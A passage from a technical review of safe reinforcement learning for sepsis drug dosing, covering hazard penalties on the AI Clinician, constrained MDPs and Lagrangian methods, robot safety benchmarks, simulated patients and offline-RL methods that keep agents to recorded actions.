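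The original agent made significantly fewer flagged choices than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference was not significant in scenario C, which had only 661 decisions. The test treated every decision as independent, but successive decisions for one patient resemble each other, so the test understates the uncertainty.

The penalty may not fully account for the 6%. The original agent learned by *policy iteration*, which computes the best policy from a model of how patients move between states, whereas the retrained agent learned by Q-learning directly from the records. Changing the algorithm can itself alter some recommendations. The natural comparison would be an agent trained by Q-learning with no penalty.

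The counts are also based on patient states that the clinicians' earlier doses helped to produce. If the agent had controlled the drugs, more or fewer patients might have had very low blood pressure, and the number of flagged choices would have changed accordingly.

### Whether performance suffered

The agent's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, and the ranges around the two figures do not overlap. Festor and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retraining made the agent safer "without negatively impacting model performance". They estimated the values by off-policy evaluation, which uses records produced by other decision-makers to judge how well a policy would do. The comparison would be hard to interpret even if those estimates were perfectly reliable.

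The two values come from different reward functions. As Festor and colleagues point out, the retrained agent loses points for its remaining flagged choices, so its value should be lower even if just as many patients survive. In the invented example, the same penalty reduced the agent's score by 4.8 points, 3 from penalties and 1.8 from lower survival. The 9.5 points for the AI Clinician also combine these two quantities, which the published figures do not separate.

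Survival scores 200 points more than death, so if lower survival explained the whole gap, there would be nearly five more deaths per hundred patients, ignoring discounting. Survival would be unchanged if the gap came entirely from penalties.

A rough calculation does not settle the matter. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues put the average record at 14.4 decisions. With a hazard rate of 1.92%, the penalties would average

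14.4 × 0.0192 × 30 ≈ 8.3 points per patient

That would explain most of the gap and leave about 1.2 points unexplained, or six deaths per thousand patients. But 17,083 admissions with 14.4 decisions each give only about 246,000 decisions, a quarter of the number in the study. The later data may therefore be in hourly steps. With about 58 decisions per patient, the penalties would come to 33 points, far more than the gap.

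The scale of the values is puzzling too. About 81% of the patients in the 2018 study survived for 90 days, which would give clinicians an average of 62 points before discounting. A value of 0 would mean that half of the patients died, and 99.5 would mean that one in 400 died. Neither survival rate is believable, so converting the 9.5 points into deaths is only illustrative.

The researchers could answer the question more directly by scoring the retrained policy with the original reward, which contains no penalties. The difference between that score and the original agent's would estimate the lost task value. Without that figure, the evidence does not fully support the statement in the University of York post that the new agent kept its performance "in terms of expected patient survival". Festor and colleagues' claim that the retrained agent still scored far above the clinicians is better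 supported, because the agent lost points for flagged choices and the clinicians did not.

### Why most flagged choices remained

The retrained agent still made 94% as many flagged choices as the original, although the scenarios did not force it to make any. Scenario A applies only to patients who get no vasopressor, and scenario C only to those who get no fluid. Scenarios B and D apply only to the maximum dose of one drug. An agent that gave everybody a low dose of vasopressor and a moderate amount of fluid would therefore have a hazard rate of zero, whatever the patients' condition. This would be poor treatment, because about two-thirds of the patients in the database never received a vasopressor and most of them presumably didn't need one.

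The flagged choices that remained must have had higher estimated values than the alternatives, even after the penalty. One possible reason is that a patient's cluster doesn't reliably indicate the vital signs that the hazard rule uses. Festor and colleagues applied the rule to each patient's measured blood pressure, but the AI Clinician gives the same recommendation for everyone in a cluster, and blood pressure is only one of the 48 features used to assign patients to clusters.

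Suppose that clinicians withheld both drugs on 100 occasions in one cluster, and that the patient's pressure was below 55 mmHg on ten of them. The agent experiences ten penalties of 30 points, so the average penalty for withholding is only

0.10 × 30 = 3 points

This is equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of survival. If withholding both drugs appears more than 3 points better for the whole cluster, the agent will recommend it on all 100 occasions, including the ten flagged ones. A large enough penalty would change the recommendation, but it would also change it for the 90 occasions when the pressure was higher. How much this matters for the AI Clinician depends on how widely pressure varies within its clusters. A mask that checked each patient's own measurements would avoid the problem, because it could block the recommendation on only the ten flagged occasions.

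Consistent with this account, the retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than before. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated. That may be true, but any dose of vasopressor, however small, avoids scenario A, so the agent could recommend too little for a patient with a blood pressure of 45 without being flagged.

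Averaging over time can also hide changes in vital signs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one four-hour period, so the average may look normal. An agent could learn from such records that patients with normal blood pressure benefit from vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes. If the 2022 study did use hourly data, this problem would have been smaller there.

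Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when blood pressure was often below 65. Because this version used hourly steps, four-hour averages cannot explain the recommendation. Jeter and colleagues also blame the survival-only reward, which does not directly reward correcting low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model trained on a small part of the original data, and that leaving out patients who never had both drugs removes the difficult decision of when to start one. Those are good reasons not to treat it as a test of the AI Clinician. By Festor and colleagues' counts, the original agent left low pressure untreated less often than doctors did.

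### Doctors' reasons and dying patients

Some flagged choices may have remained because they were reasonable. To find out when clinicians made such choices, Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict flagged decisions from the patient's features. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If most of these patients survived, the agent would learn from the records that withholding treatment works, and a penalty of 30 points might not outweigh that.

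In the same analysis, other flagged decisions look more like mistakes. In scenario B, these decisions were more common in patients with severe organ failure, and the researchers suggest that some of these patients had needed a high dose earlier and were left on it by oversight. In scenario D, clinicians were more likely to give large amounts of fluid to patients who were passing little urine, a common response that can cause harm without helping the kidneys.

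A hazard rule based on recorded measurements cannot distinguish these oversights from the exceptions that Festor and colleagues think doctors made knowingly, so the penalty applies equally to both.

They also acknowledge that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. When a patient is dying and doctors have stopped trying to prolong life, leaving low blood pressure untreated is not an error. These cases inflate the number of clinicians' decisions that are flagged and distort what the agent learns. Because these patients die after their low blood pressure goes untreated, withholding the drugs may look more dangerous than it is for other patients.

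The 2018 rule for excluding such patients removed people who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection if they had received a vasopressor that doctors then stopped, but it would have kept patients whose doctors decided never to start the drug. If one of these patients also got little or no fluid while pressure was below 55, every such decision would count towards scenario A. This scenario accounts for most of the total, so even a modest number of these patients could affect the comparison between clinicians and agents.

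### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

None of the four scenarios concerns the change from one dose to the next. An agent could satisfy all of them and still move a patient from no vasopressor to the maximum in a single step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) had already studied this hazard. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so patients react quickly to a change. A sudden reduction can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

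The researchers worked with a deep Q-network, not the AI Clinician. The network chose from the same kind of grid of 25 doses. It earned 15 points if the patient survived for 90 days, lost 15 if not, and received smaller rewards for improvements in organ function and lactate. The researchers looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the top level, which had a median dose of 0.786 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had made such a jump in 57 of the 2,160 test patients (2.6%), while the agent would have recommended at least one for 756 of them (35%).

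*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) examines this hazard as part of a broader analysis of what can go wrong in treatment. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through the steps of treatment and asked what would happen if someone omitted a step or did it late or wrongly. They listed 19 possible causes of an abrupt change in dose. Five concerned the agent's design or training data, and the others included a kinked line, a failed pump and a nurse's miscalculation. Retraining the agent can address only some of these causes.

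To reduce the jumps, the researchers made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the agent's state, because an agent that does not know the last dose cannot tell whether the next one is a jump. They also added a penalty to the *loss*, the error that the network tries to reduce during training, and left the reward unchanged. The added term was

λ₂ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

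where the change is the dose with the highest Q minus the previous dose, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty.

The number of patients with a maximum jump fell by 77.5%, from 756 to 170 (7.9%). The penalty had a much smaller effect on the AI Clinician, but the measures differ, because Jia and colleagues counted patients with at least one jump and Festor and colleagues counted decisions. The modified agent still recommended a jump for about three times as many patients as the clinicians did, so the 2021 paper's conclusion that it met the requirement for sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" seems generous.

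The cut-off of 0.75 is also very narrow. The median dose at the second-lowest level was 0.04, so a move from there to the top is a change of 0.746 and goes unpenalised, although it would have almost the same effect on a patient as a penalised change of 0.786. However, Jia and colleagues found that the modified agent's doses were smoother overall, so it probably did not just replace the largest jumps with slightly smaller ones.

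The researchers introduced both changes together, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. As written, the penalty gives training almost no direction, because training adjusts the network's parameters in tiny steps that almost never change which dose has the highest Q. The information about the previous dose may have mattered more.

Jia and colleagues' performance figures are easier to interpret than those for the AI Clinician, because the reward stayed the same. The estimated value was 10.9 for the unmodified agent, 8.07 for the modified one and 7.16 for clinicians, so the modified agent lost about three-quarters of the estimated advantage over clinicians. The researchers stress that it still scored higher than the clinicians and was safer, but the remaining advantage of 0.91 points is small and they report no margin of error. Smoother dosing may not account for the whole loss. The modified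 agent also recommended a vasopressor less often, 24% of the time compared with 38% before and 15% for clinicians, so it moved closer to the clinicians in both how abruptly it changed the dose and how often it used the drug.

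## Capping the expected amount of hazard

A penalty sets how much reward the agent loses for each flagged action, and the size of that loss affects how many flagged actions it takes. Festor and colleagues had to retrain the AI Clinician to find out what effect their penalty would have. A designer who knows how much hazard is acceptable can instead set that amount as the limit and have the algorithm search for a penalty that meets it.

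### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a second signal to the reward, called the *cost*, and a cap d on its expected total. Cost here means a measure of hazard, not a loss of performance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

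maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_C is the same sum for costs.

If the cost is the hazard rule h(s, a) and γ is close to 1, J_C is roughly the expected number of flagged actions per patient. With 14 decisions per patient, a 2% hazard rate gives a J_C of about 0.28.

The framework also allows several costs, each with its own cap. A designer could cap each of the four sepsis scenarios separately, so that untreated low blood pressure, which dominates the total, would not hide changes in the other three. Because the cost is not part of the reward, J_R measures only the task value, unlike the AI Clinician's score after retraining.

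For a small model with known probabilities, a computer can find the best policy exactly by linear programming. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

maximize Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s′, Σ x(s′, b) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · x(s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability that a patient starts in s′, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ from s after action a. The last line makes the number of visits to each state equal the number of arrivals. No x may be negative. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. A system the size of the AI Clinician has only 18,750 unknowns.

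### Searching for the right penalty

Neural networks need another method, which usually starts from the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent picks the multiplier λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the cap, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the cap, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the task value. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best policy under the cap.

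In practice the algorithm alternates between the two sides. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent trains on r − λc, the same penalised reward as before. The algorithm then measures the cost of the new policy and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

The penalty λ rises while the expected hazard exceeds the cap and falls while it is below the cap. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

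In the invented dosing example, suppose the cap on the hazard rate is 5%, the step size is 20, and the agent finds its best policy in every round. With λ = 0, the agent gives everyone the maximum dose. The hazard rate is 95 percentage points above the cap, so λ rises by 20 × 0.95 = 19. The agent then stops giving the dose to patients without the special indication, and the hazard rate falls to 10%. This is 5 points above the cap, so λ rises by 1 per round, and the hazard rate stays at twice the cap for 22 rounds. When λ reaches 41, the agent withholds the dose from everyone, and the hazard rate falls to zero. Because this is below the cap, λ drops back to 40, and the agent gives the dose to indicated patients again, assuming it does so when the two choices are worth the same. From then on, the hazard rate alternates between 10% and zero.

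The multiplier also tells the designer what the cap costs at the margin.

| Cap on the hazard rate | Best task value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81.8 |
| 10% | 80 |
| 5% | 78 |
| 0% | 76 |

When the allowance is below 10%, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.4 points of task value (the multiplier of 40 times 0.01). Above 10%, the same increase adds only 0.02 points.

### Why the best policy tosses a coin

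The 78 in the table requires a policy that randomises. Let p be the share of patients without the indication who get the maximum dose, and q the share of patients with it. Then

task value = 76 + 1.8p + 4q

hazard rate = 0.9p + 0.1q

A flagged dose earns 40 points for an indicated patient and 2 points otherwise, so the policy should use its whole allowance on indicated patients. A 5% allowance covers half of them. With p = 0 and q = 0.5, the task value is 78. The restriction lowers the task value by 3.8 points, compared with 5.8 for a complete ban.

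A deterministic policy has to make the same choice for all indicated patients. Treating them all gives a hazard rate of 10%, which exceeds the cap, so the best it can do is withhold the dose from everyone and earn 76. A fixed penalty doesn't help, because the agent treats all indicated patients when the penalty is below 40 and none when it is above 40. At exactly 40, treating half scores no better than treating all or none. PPO can represent a policy that treats half the patients at random because it keeps a probability for each action, but an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, as the AI Clinician does, cannot.

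The coin toss matters less when there are many groups of patients. If each patient needs only one decision, the best policy ranks the groups by how much reward a flagged dose brings and gives flagged doses in that order until the allowance runs out. Only the last group to receive them has to be split by coin toss.

The result is still strange for the patients in that group. Of two people with the same condition and the same record, one gets a 90% chance of survival and the other gets 70%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 with the indication miss the dose, and about ten of them die who would have lived if they had received it. This kind of rationing makes sense for intensive-care beds, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to others, but it makes little sense for a drug dose, because the danger to one patient doesn't depend on how many others received it.

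Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make a similar distinction for robots in *SB-TRPO*. They think a positive cap suits things like battery use or wear, where some is acceptable. They reject it for collisions with people, because it explicitly permits some collisions.

An average also doesn't show how the hazard is distributed among patients. A J_C of 0.28 could mean one flagged dose for 28% of patients, or a flagged dose at all 14 decisions for 2% of them. In robot tasks, a few very bad episodes tend to pull up the average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains that this happens because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. On one navigation task, Wagner and colleagues trained a robot whose average cost was 18 per episode. It had no violations in 68% of episodes, so the remaining episodes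 averaged about 56. This robot would count as safe under the cap of 25 that most researchers use for such tasks.

Uneven costs are also hard to learn from human judgements. Li and colleagues tested an agent that inferred the cost from comparisons between pairs of episodes and from labels of each episode as safe or unsafe. They simulated these judgements from the true costs. The inferred cost was 85% accurate, but it underestimated the cost of bad episodes. The agent's average cost settled at the cap of 20 by its own estimate, but the true average was 27. This sort of error is tolerable when a rule only has to tell good episodes from bad ones, but not when it caps the average cost, which depends on the size of each cost.

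### The first neural-network experiments

The early case for caps was that the size of a penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" robot, rewarding it for running in a wide circle and penalizing it for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the ant maximized its reward despite massive penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may work, but a designer would have to find it again for every new robot.

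The adjustable multiplier did better but reacted late. The ant stayed roughly within its cap until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its hazard rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on simpler tasks but substantially reduced the reward.

The researchers' own algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), recomputes the multiplier from scratch at each update. It predicts how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the most reward among those predicted to stay under the cap. The cost of the new policy is provably at most

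d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the change and ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choices raise the expected cost in any state. This guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost could exceed the cap by 1,400 times ε. In the experiments CPO stayed far closer to the cap than that, so the evidence for it is mainly empirical.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) kept the slow multiplier and included the penalty in the reward that the agent's critic learns from. They tested the method, RCPO, on six simulated robots, with average motor torque capped at 25%. Unlike many later papers, theirs reports the reward the same robots received without the penalty.

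| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 24% | 72.7 | 77% |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 | 18% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 26% | 1,139 | 44% |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 24.3% | 606 | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 26.7% | 1,547 | 52% |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 15.2% | 1,032 | 79% |

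In the Walker2d row, the robot trained with no penalty already met the cap, so the best policy under the cap earns at least 3,364. RCPO lost 82% of the reward without lowering the torque, and that loss comes entirely from poor learning. The losses in the other rows probably come from both the cap and poor learning. The ant used only 15% torque when the cap allowed 25%, so it gave up more reward than the cap required.

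Choosing a fixed penalty was no easier here. With a coefficient of 0.1, the ant kept 77% of its reward, but HalfCheetah's fell to slightly below zero. At that coefficient, the humanoid earned almost twice as much as it did with no penalty, but still exceeded the cap.

### Newer methods on simulated robots

Most recent tests use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. In its navigation tasks, the robot has to reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the right button (Button) while avoiding obstacles. In its locomotion tasks, the robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. An episode typically lasts 1,000 steps and each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, so the usual cap of 25 allows violations in 2.5% of steps.

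Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tackle the late reaction that troubled the ant. Their method adds an immediate correction to the slow multiplier:

λ_eff = λ + α · max(J_C − d, 0) / ‖∇J_C‖²

The gradient ∇J_C measures how strongly the expected hazard responds to changes in the policy. The method makes a smaller correction when the response is strong, because a large one would overshoot, and a larger correction when the response is weak. The correction is zero once the policy meets the cap, so it leaves the best capped policy unchanged.

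CSPO kept its average cost below the cap of 25 on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest reward of the methods that met the cap, though some margins were small. It did not always have the highest reward on the other five. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS, an older method that also met the cap. The comparison did not include an uncapped agent, so it does not show how much reward any method lost because of the cap.

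A cap of zero causes a different problem because the cost can never fall below it. The multiplier can therefore only rise, and its starting value strongly affects the result. CPO also has trouble with a zero cap, because whenever it cannot meet the cap in one update, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. If a robot can earn its reward only in a room with a hazard, for example, the quickest way to reduce the cost at first is to stay out of the room, and a robot that does so never learns to cross it safely.

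Wagner and colleagues therefore require only part of the possible reduction. If π_k is the current policy and c* is the lowest cost reachable in one update, the next policy has to satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β · (J_C(π_k) − c*)

They used β = 0.75, which leaves part of each update free to improve the reward. The table gives results for seven of the eleven methods they compared on Point Goal, in the version with the most hazards. The cap was zero for every method.

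| Method | Average reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% |

Methods that avoided violations more often earned less reward. A negative reward means that the robot moved away from its targets overall. SB-TRPO is a reasonable compromise, but a robot that breaks a supposedly absolute rule in a third of its episodes is far from safe. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and the researchers recommend adding a safeguard at deployment.

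*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much faster simulator and uses it to test seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cap of 25. Ordinary PPO met the cap in 12% of the 24 cases. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96%, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the agents within the cap only twice. P3O, a penalty-based method, had the highest reward eight times and met the cap in 71% of cases.

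Some of this ranking reflects tuning. On Point Push, three of the capped methods earned between 25 and 34. After the researchers changed one general PPO setting, which limits how far the policy moves in each update, all three earned about 81. The cap stayed the same, so these agents had been losing more than half of their possible reward for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers also found that with five training runs, the margin of error on a final score was about 22% of its average. The CSPO and SB-TRPO experiments used five runs each, so their smaller differences deserve little weight.

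### How much reward a tight cap takes

A cap does not reduce performance if the best unrestricted policy already meets it. This was true in Walker2d, and seems to have been true in two of Tomilin and colleagues' test cases, where ordinary PPO met the cap and earned more reward than any capped agent that also met it.

When the cap does bind, the loss in performance depends largely on whether the agent can earn its reward outside the hazard. The same researchers traced a robot's path through one episode of Point Goal. Ordinary PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 targets, while a capped agent drove around most of them and reached 31. In Point Circle, the robot earns its reward by orbiting at a set distance from the centre, and on the hardest level that orbit lies outside the permitted area. The ordinary agent spent the whole episode out of bounds. The capped agent had to follow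 a tighter circle than the rewarded one, and it could not have made up the lost reward by taking a detour.

Li and colleagues test the effect of tightening the cap most directly. They normally give each task its own cap, but in one experiment they set every cap to 20. The table compares the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, under the looser and tighter caps on four tasks.

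| Task | Looser cap | Return | Tighter cap | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,803 | 5 | 2,619 | 7% |
| Walker2d | 20 | 3,075 | 5 | 3,057 | 1% |
| Humanoid | 20 | 6,248 | 5 | 5,876 | 6% |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 20 | 1.81 | 62% |

PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its return on Push, which is a steep drop but not the fall to near zero that the researchers report for all methods on Push and Button. The return on Goal stayed at 23.5 because its cap was already 20, so the experiment doesn't show that agents could maintain that return under a tighter cap.

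A cap lowers performance less on running tasks than on pushing tasks. A robot with a speed limit can run just below it at every step and lose almost no speed. A robot that has to steer a box past pillars collides because its control is imprecise, and it can avoid this only by becoming more skilful or by attempting the task less. The Button task adds moving obstacles. A tight cap lowers performance a lot on such tasks partly because it discourages the practice that would make the robot skilful, so a better learning algorithm might recover some of the loss.

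Drug doses could resemble either case. A cap on maximum vasopressor doses lowers performance only slightly if the next dose down works nearly as well, but substantially if many patients need the maximum.

### Simulated sepsis patients

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested capped agents on sepsis. They fitted 770 patient simulators to records from MIMIC-III, the database behind the AI Clinician. The agent sets the oxygen level and the rates of vasopressor and fluids. Its reward rises as the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, falls. The hazard at each decision is the number of limits the patient has crossed, out of three: too much vasopressor, blood lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, or oxygen saturation of 88% or less.

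The capped agent was TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines the adjustable multiplier with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy changes in each update. The researchers trained it on a model of the whole population, a model of a cluster of similar patients, or the simulator of the individual patient. They then tested all three versions on 70 patients not included in the population and cluster models. The results are for treatment decisions made at fixed intervals.

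| Trained on | Average SOFA score | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| Cluster | 7.23 | 91.5% |
| Individual patient | 6.41 | 97.5% |

Safety differed sharply between patients, which the averages don't show. Under the population agent, the share of safe time averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation at that average is about 31, which occurs when 89% of patients are safe all the time and 11% never are. Most of the simulated patients must therefore have had almost no unsafe time, while a small group had high lactate for most of their stay. The version trained on the individual patient reduced the problem, but it needed a simulator fitted to that patient's full record, which no hospital has when treatment begins.

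Ordinary SAC, PPO and TRPO agents showed the same overall benefit from patient-specific training, so that benefit is not evidence of what a cap does. On ten patients, a capped agent trained on the individual patient kept lactate in the safe range 100% of the time, compared with 84% for DQN, an ordinary agent. But DQN learned from a fixed set of records that the capped agent had produced, while the capped agent could practise on the simulated patient, and that difference alone could explain the gap.

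The simulator may also understate how much performance is lost by reducing hazard. Its SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose, as the clinical score does, and the reward subtracts a further penalty for the drug. In the equations that guide the simulator, vasopressors also raise lactate. An agent that gives less of the drug can therefore both improve its reward and reduce its hazard. In real care, the two goals conflict whenever a patient needs the drug to maintain blood pressure, which is not among the six variables that describe these simulated patients.

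A second set of simulators, for acute hypotension, does include differences between patients. The agent trained on the population kept mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg for only 53% of the time with fixed intervals and 54% when it could choose its own. Agents trained on the individual patient did so for 78% and 96% of the time, respectively. These figures are rough because there were only ten test patients, but a cap on expected hazard evidently gave little protection to patients who differed from the model the agent had trained on.

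## Keeping to actions found in the records

Masks, penalties and caps still let the agent choose a dose that no rule flags but that clinicians hardly ever gave. An agent that learns from fixed records often chooses such doses because it tends to overestimate their value. Since 2017, researchers have developed several ways to restrict an agent to supported actions, meaning those with enough records to judge them by. These limits guard against errors in the agent's estimates, but they can still allow a harmful action that is common in the records or exclude a good one that is rare.

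### Why rare actions look too good

Suppose the records contain 120 similar patients. Clinicians gave 100 of them a standard dose, and 90 of those survived. They tried each of ten other doses on two patients. The true chance of survival with each of these rare doses is 70%. If survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100, the expected reward is 80 for the standard dose and 40 for each rare dose.

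Both patients on a given rare dose survive with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and the agent then values that dose at 100. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.49)¹⁰ = 99.9%

An agent that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose a rare dose. The estimated survival rate for that dose is 100%, but 30% of patients given it die, compared with 10% on the standard dose. The estimate for each dose is correct on average, but the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that is too high by chance.

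The table shows how the problem shrinks with more patients per rare dose, if the standard dose still shows 90% survival.

| Patients on each rare dose | Chance that a rare dose looks best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 7% |

The AI Clinician's developers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. In this example, that cut-off could still leave the agent choosing a worse dose most of the time.

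When treatment involves several decisions, the error spreads. Q-learning values an action partly by the highest estimate in the next state, so a dose that looks good by luck also inflates the value of earlier doses that lead to it, even those with plenty of records. An agent that can experiment will try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that an agent with fixed records never gets that correction.

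They call the wider problem *extrapolation error*. A neural network gives a value to every action, even one that nobody took, and that value can be badly wrong. They trained two agents side by side on a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same stored experience, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

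Wu, Li and colleagues found in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (2023) that an unrestricted deep Q-learning agent for treating sepsis recommended higher vasopressor doses than clinicians gave. They built another agent that, for patients with little organ failure, learned from the clinician's actual next dose instead of the dose with the highest estimated value. It recommended less vasopressor than the unrestricted agent. Its estimated survival rate was 97.8%, compared with 97.5% for the same design without the clinicians' doses and 83.3% for the clinicians. The implied fall in deaths from about 17% to 2% is too large to believe, so the small difference between the two designs doesn't mean much either.

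### SPIBB: copying clinicians where data are thin

An early remedy was to count the records. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed a method known as SPIBB, which copies the recorded policy wherever there is too little data to improve on it:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) if N(s, a) < N_min

Here π_b is the recorded policy, N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s, and N_min is a threshold the designer sets. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

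With a threshold of 20 in the dosing example, each rare dose keeps its recorded probability of 1 in 60, and the standard dose keeps the remaining five-sixths. The agent therefore copies the clinicians exactly and scores 73.3 points. A looser version lets the agent choose a thinly recorded action less often than clinicians did, but never more often. The agent then drops the rare doses that look bad and keeps those that look good by chance at 1 in 60. It averages 76.7 points, compared with about 40 for the unrestricted agent.

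Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy is worse than the recorded one by no more than

(4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2 / N_min) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ))

minus the improvement that the agent estimates from the records. V_max is the largest possible total reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a system the size of the AI Clinician, reducing this expression to 10 points with 95% confidence would take a threshold of about 17 billion records for each dose in each state. The researchers used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20, so the practical case for SPIBB rests on their experiments.

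In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid on which its moves sometimes took it in the wrong direction. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets and measured both the average performance of the resulting policies and that of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning beat the recorded policy on average but sometimes produced a disastrous policy, even from a large dataset, because a few moves appeared in the data only once or twice. The looser version of SPIBB did better than the recorded policy even in its worst 1% of runs, although the proof doesn't cover that version. On other problems, where the recorded policy was poor and the dataset small, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better.

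### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Counting works when states repeat, as the AI Clinician's 750 clusters do. If an agent uses a patient's exact measurements, almost every state is new. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup started from a simple rule for repeated states and then adapted it to neural networks. In *batch-constrained Q-learning*, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, b), with the maximum taken over actions b recorded in s′

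This method uses the masked update described earlier and permits only actions found in the records. If an action taken in a given state always has the same result and the records contain complete histories, the method provably finds the best policy that stays within the records. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the records.

When an action's outcome is certain, one record shows everything the action can do, but one patient's survival shows very little about a dose. In the dosing example, clinicians gave every rare dose at least once, so this rule would permit all ten.

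Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a stricter test for discrete actions. They trained a network G to predict how likely each action was in the records, and permitted only

P(s) = all actions a with G(a|s) / max G(b|s) > τ

The agent can choose an action only if that action's predicted probability is more than τ times that of the most common action. A τ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a τ close to 1 gives imitation. The researchers used 0.3. In the dosing example, the ratio for each rare dose is 2/100 = 0.02, so only the standard dose remains and the agent earns the full 80 points.

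An action can pass the ratio test on little evidence. In a state with ten records, an action taken twice passes if the most common action was taken six times.

The researchers tested the method on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps recorded from a partly trained agent that often moved at random. It did better than every other offline method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the recorded agent playing without the random moves. The researchers describe this as closer to "robust imitation". The new agent usefully avoided the recorded agent's random mistakes but found little that was new.

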